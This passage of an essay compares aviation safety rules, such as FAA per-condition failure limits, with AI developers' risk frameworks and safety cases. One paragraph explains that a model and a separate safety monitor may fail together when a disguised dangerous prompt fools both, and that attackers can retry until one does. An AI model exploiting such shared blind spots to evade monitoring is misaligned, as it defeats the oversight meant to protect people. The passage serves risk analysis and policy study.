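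With a separate limit for each level of severity, an aircraft maker can't compensate for a catastrophic failure that is too likely by making the reading lights more reliable, as it could with a single total. Nobody has to decide how many cases of discomfort equal one death, either.

But these limits, like the weights in a benchmark, depend on how the units are divided. They apply to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with 100 catastrophic conditions, each at its limit, could have a total probability of catastrophic failure of about one in ten million per flight hour. If an engineer divided one condition into ten narrower ones, the full limit would apply to each.

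The FAA also has a worst-case rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. With narrow exceptions, a maker can't satisfy this rule by arguing that the failure is extremely unlikely. The FAA also says that a calculated probability is usually not enough by itself, because the calculations are uncertain, and it expects makers to justify their assumptions and data.

Nobody could confirm by testing alone that an aircraft failure happens at most once in a billion flight hours, since that would take about three billion hours without one. Engineers instead work out how failures combine. Two independent faults that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being present in a given hour will coincide about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't hold if both faults have the same cause, so the FAA has manufacturers look for common causes.

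It can also break down if one fault goes unnoticed. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the current guide, explains that earlier rules allowed the FAA to approve an aircraft with a hidden fault that a second fault could make catastrophic. Makers must now limit how likely such combinations are.

An AI developer could try the same approach with layers of protection. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, and a separate monitor missed one dangerous answer in 10,000, both would fail on one request in 100 million, as long as their failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a prompt that disguises a dangerous request as a harmless one may fool the model and the monitor for the same reason, and an attacker can keep trying prompts until one fools both.

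The FAA accepts that complex, integrated systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, so it lets their makers rely partly on controls over how they write requirements, design the system and check it. These controls are stricter where a failure would be worse. This approach is harder to apply to a language model, because its behaviour comes largely from training and engineers can't trace it to written requirements.

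### Probability and severity in AI rules

AI frameworks use much of the same vocabulary as aviation but not its numerical limits. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarizes how the company meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It says OpenAI estimates the "severity and probability of harm" from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. OpenAI is still working out how to assess manipulation.

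OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. OpenAI instead sorts models into tiers by capability, then judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, with a safety margin. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a higher tier, it may treat the model as if it had.

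Treating an uncertain case as dangerous is a cautious and sensible way to handle the weak evidence from clean tests. But an outside reader can't tell what probability of disaster would have stopped a release, so the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is hard to refute, even for someone with better estimates than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also defines grave harm differently in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An incident that cost $5 billion would be over the governance framework's limit but far below the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI explains that the governance framework follows legal definitions, while the older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

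Other developers' rules are no easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which has a threshold for cyberattacks based on "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure for the harm or the scale. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe abilities, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. A model with the ability OpenAI describes could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if few attackers could get access to the model.

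Safety cases would come closer to aviation practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company had introduced safety cases by November. A safety case can combine a measured failure rate with evidence about access limits and monitoring, which is useful when the failure is too rare for any test to find. Readers could check the argument much more easily if it also stated the probability and severity of failure it treats as acceptable.
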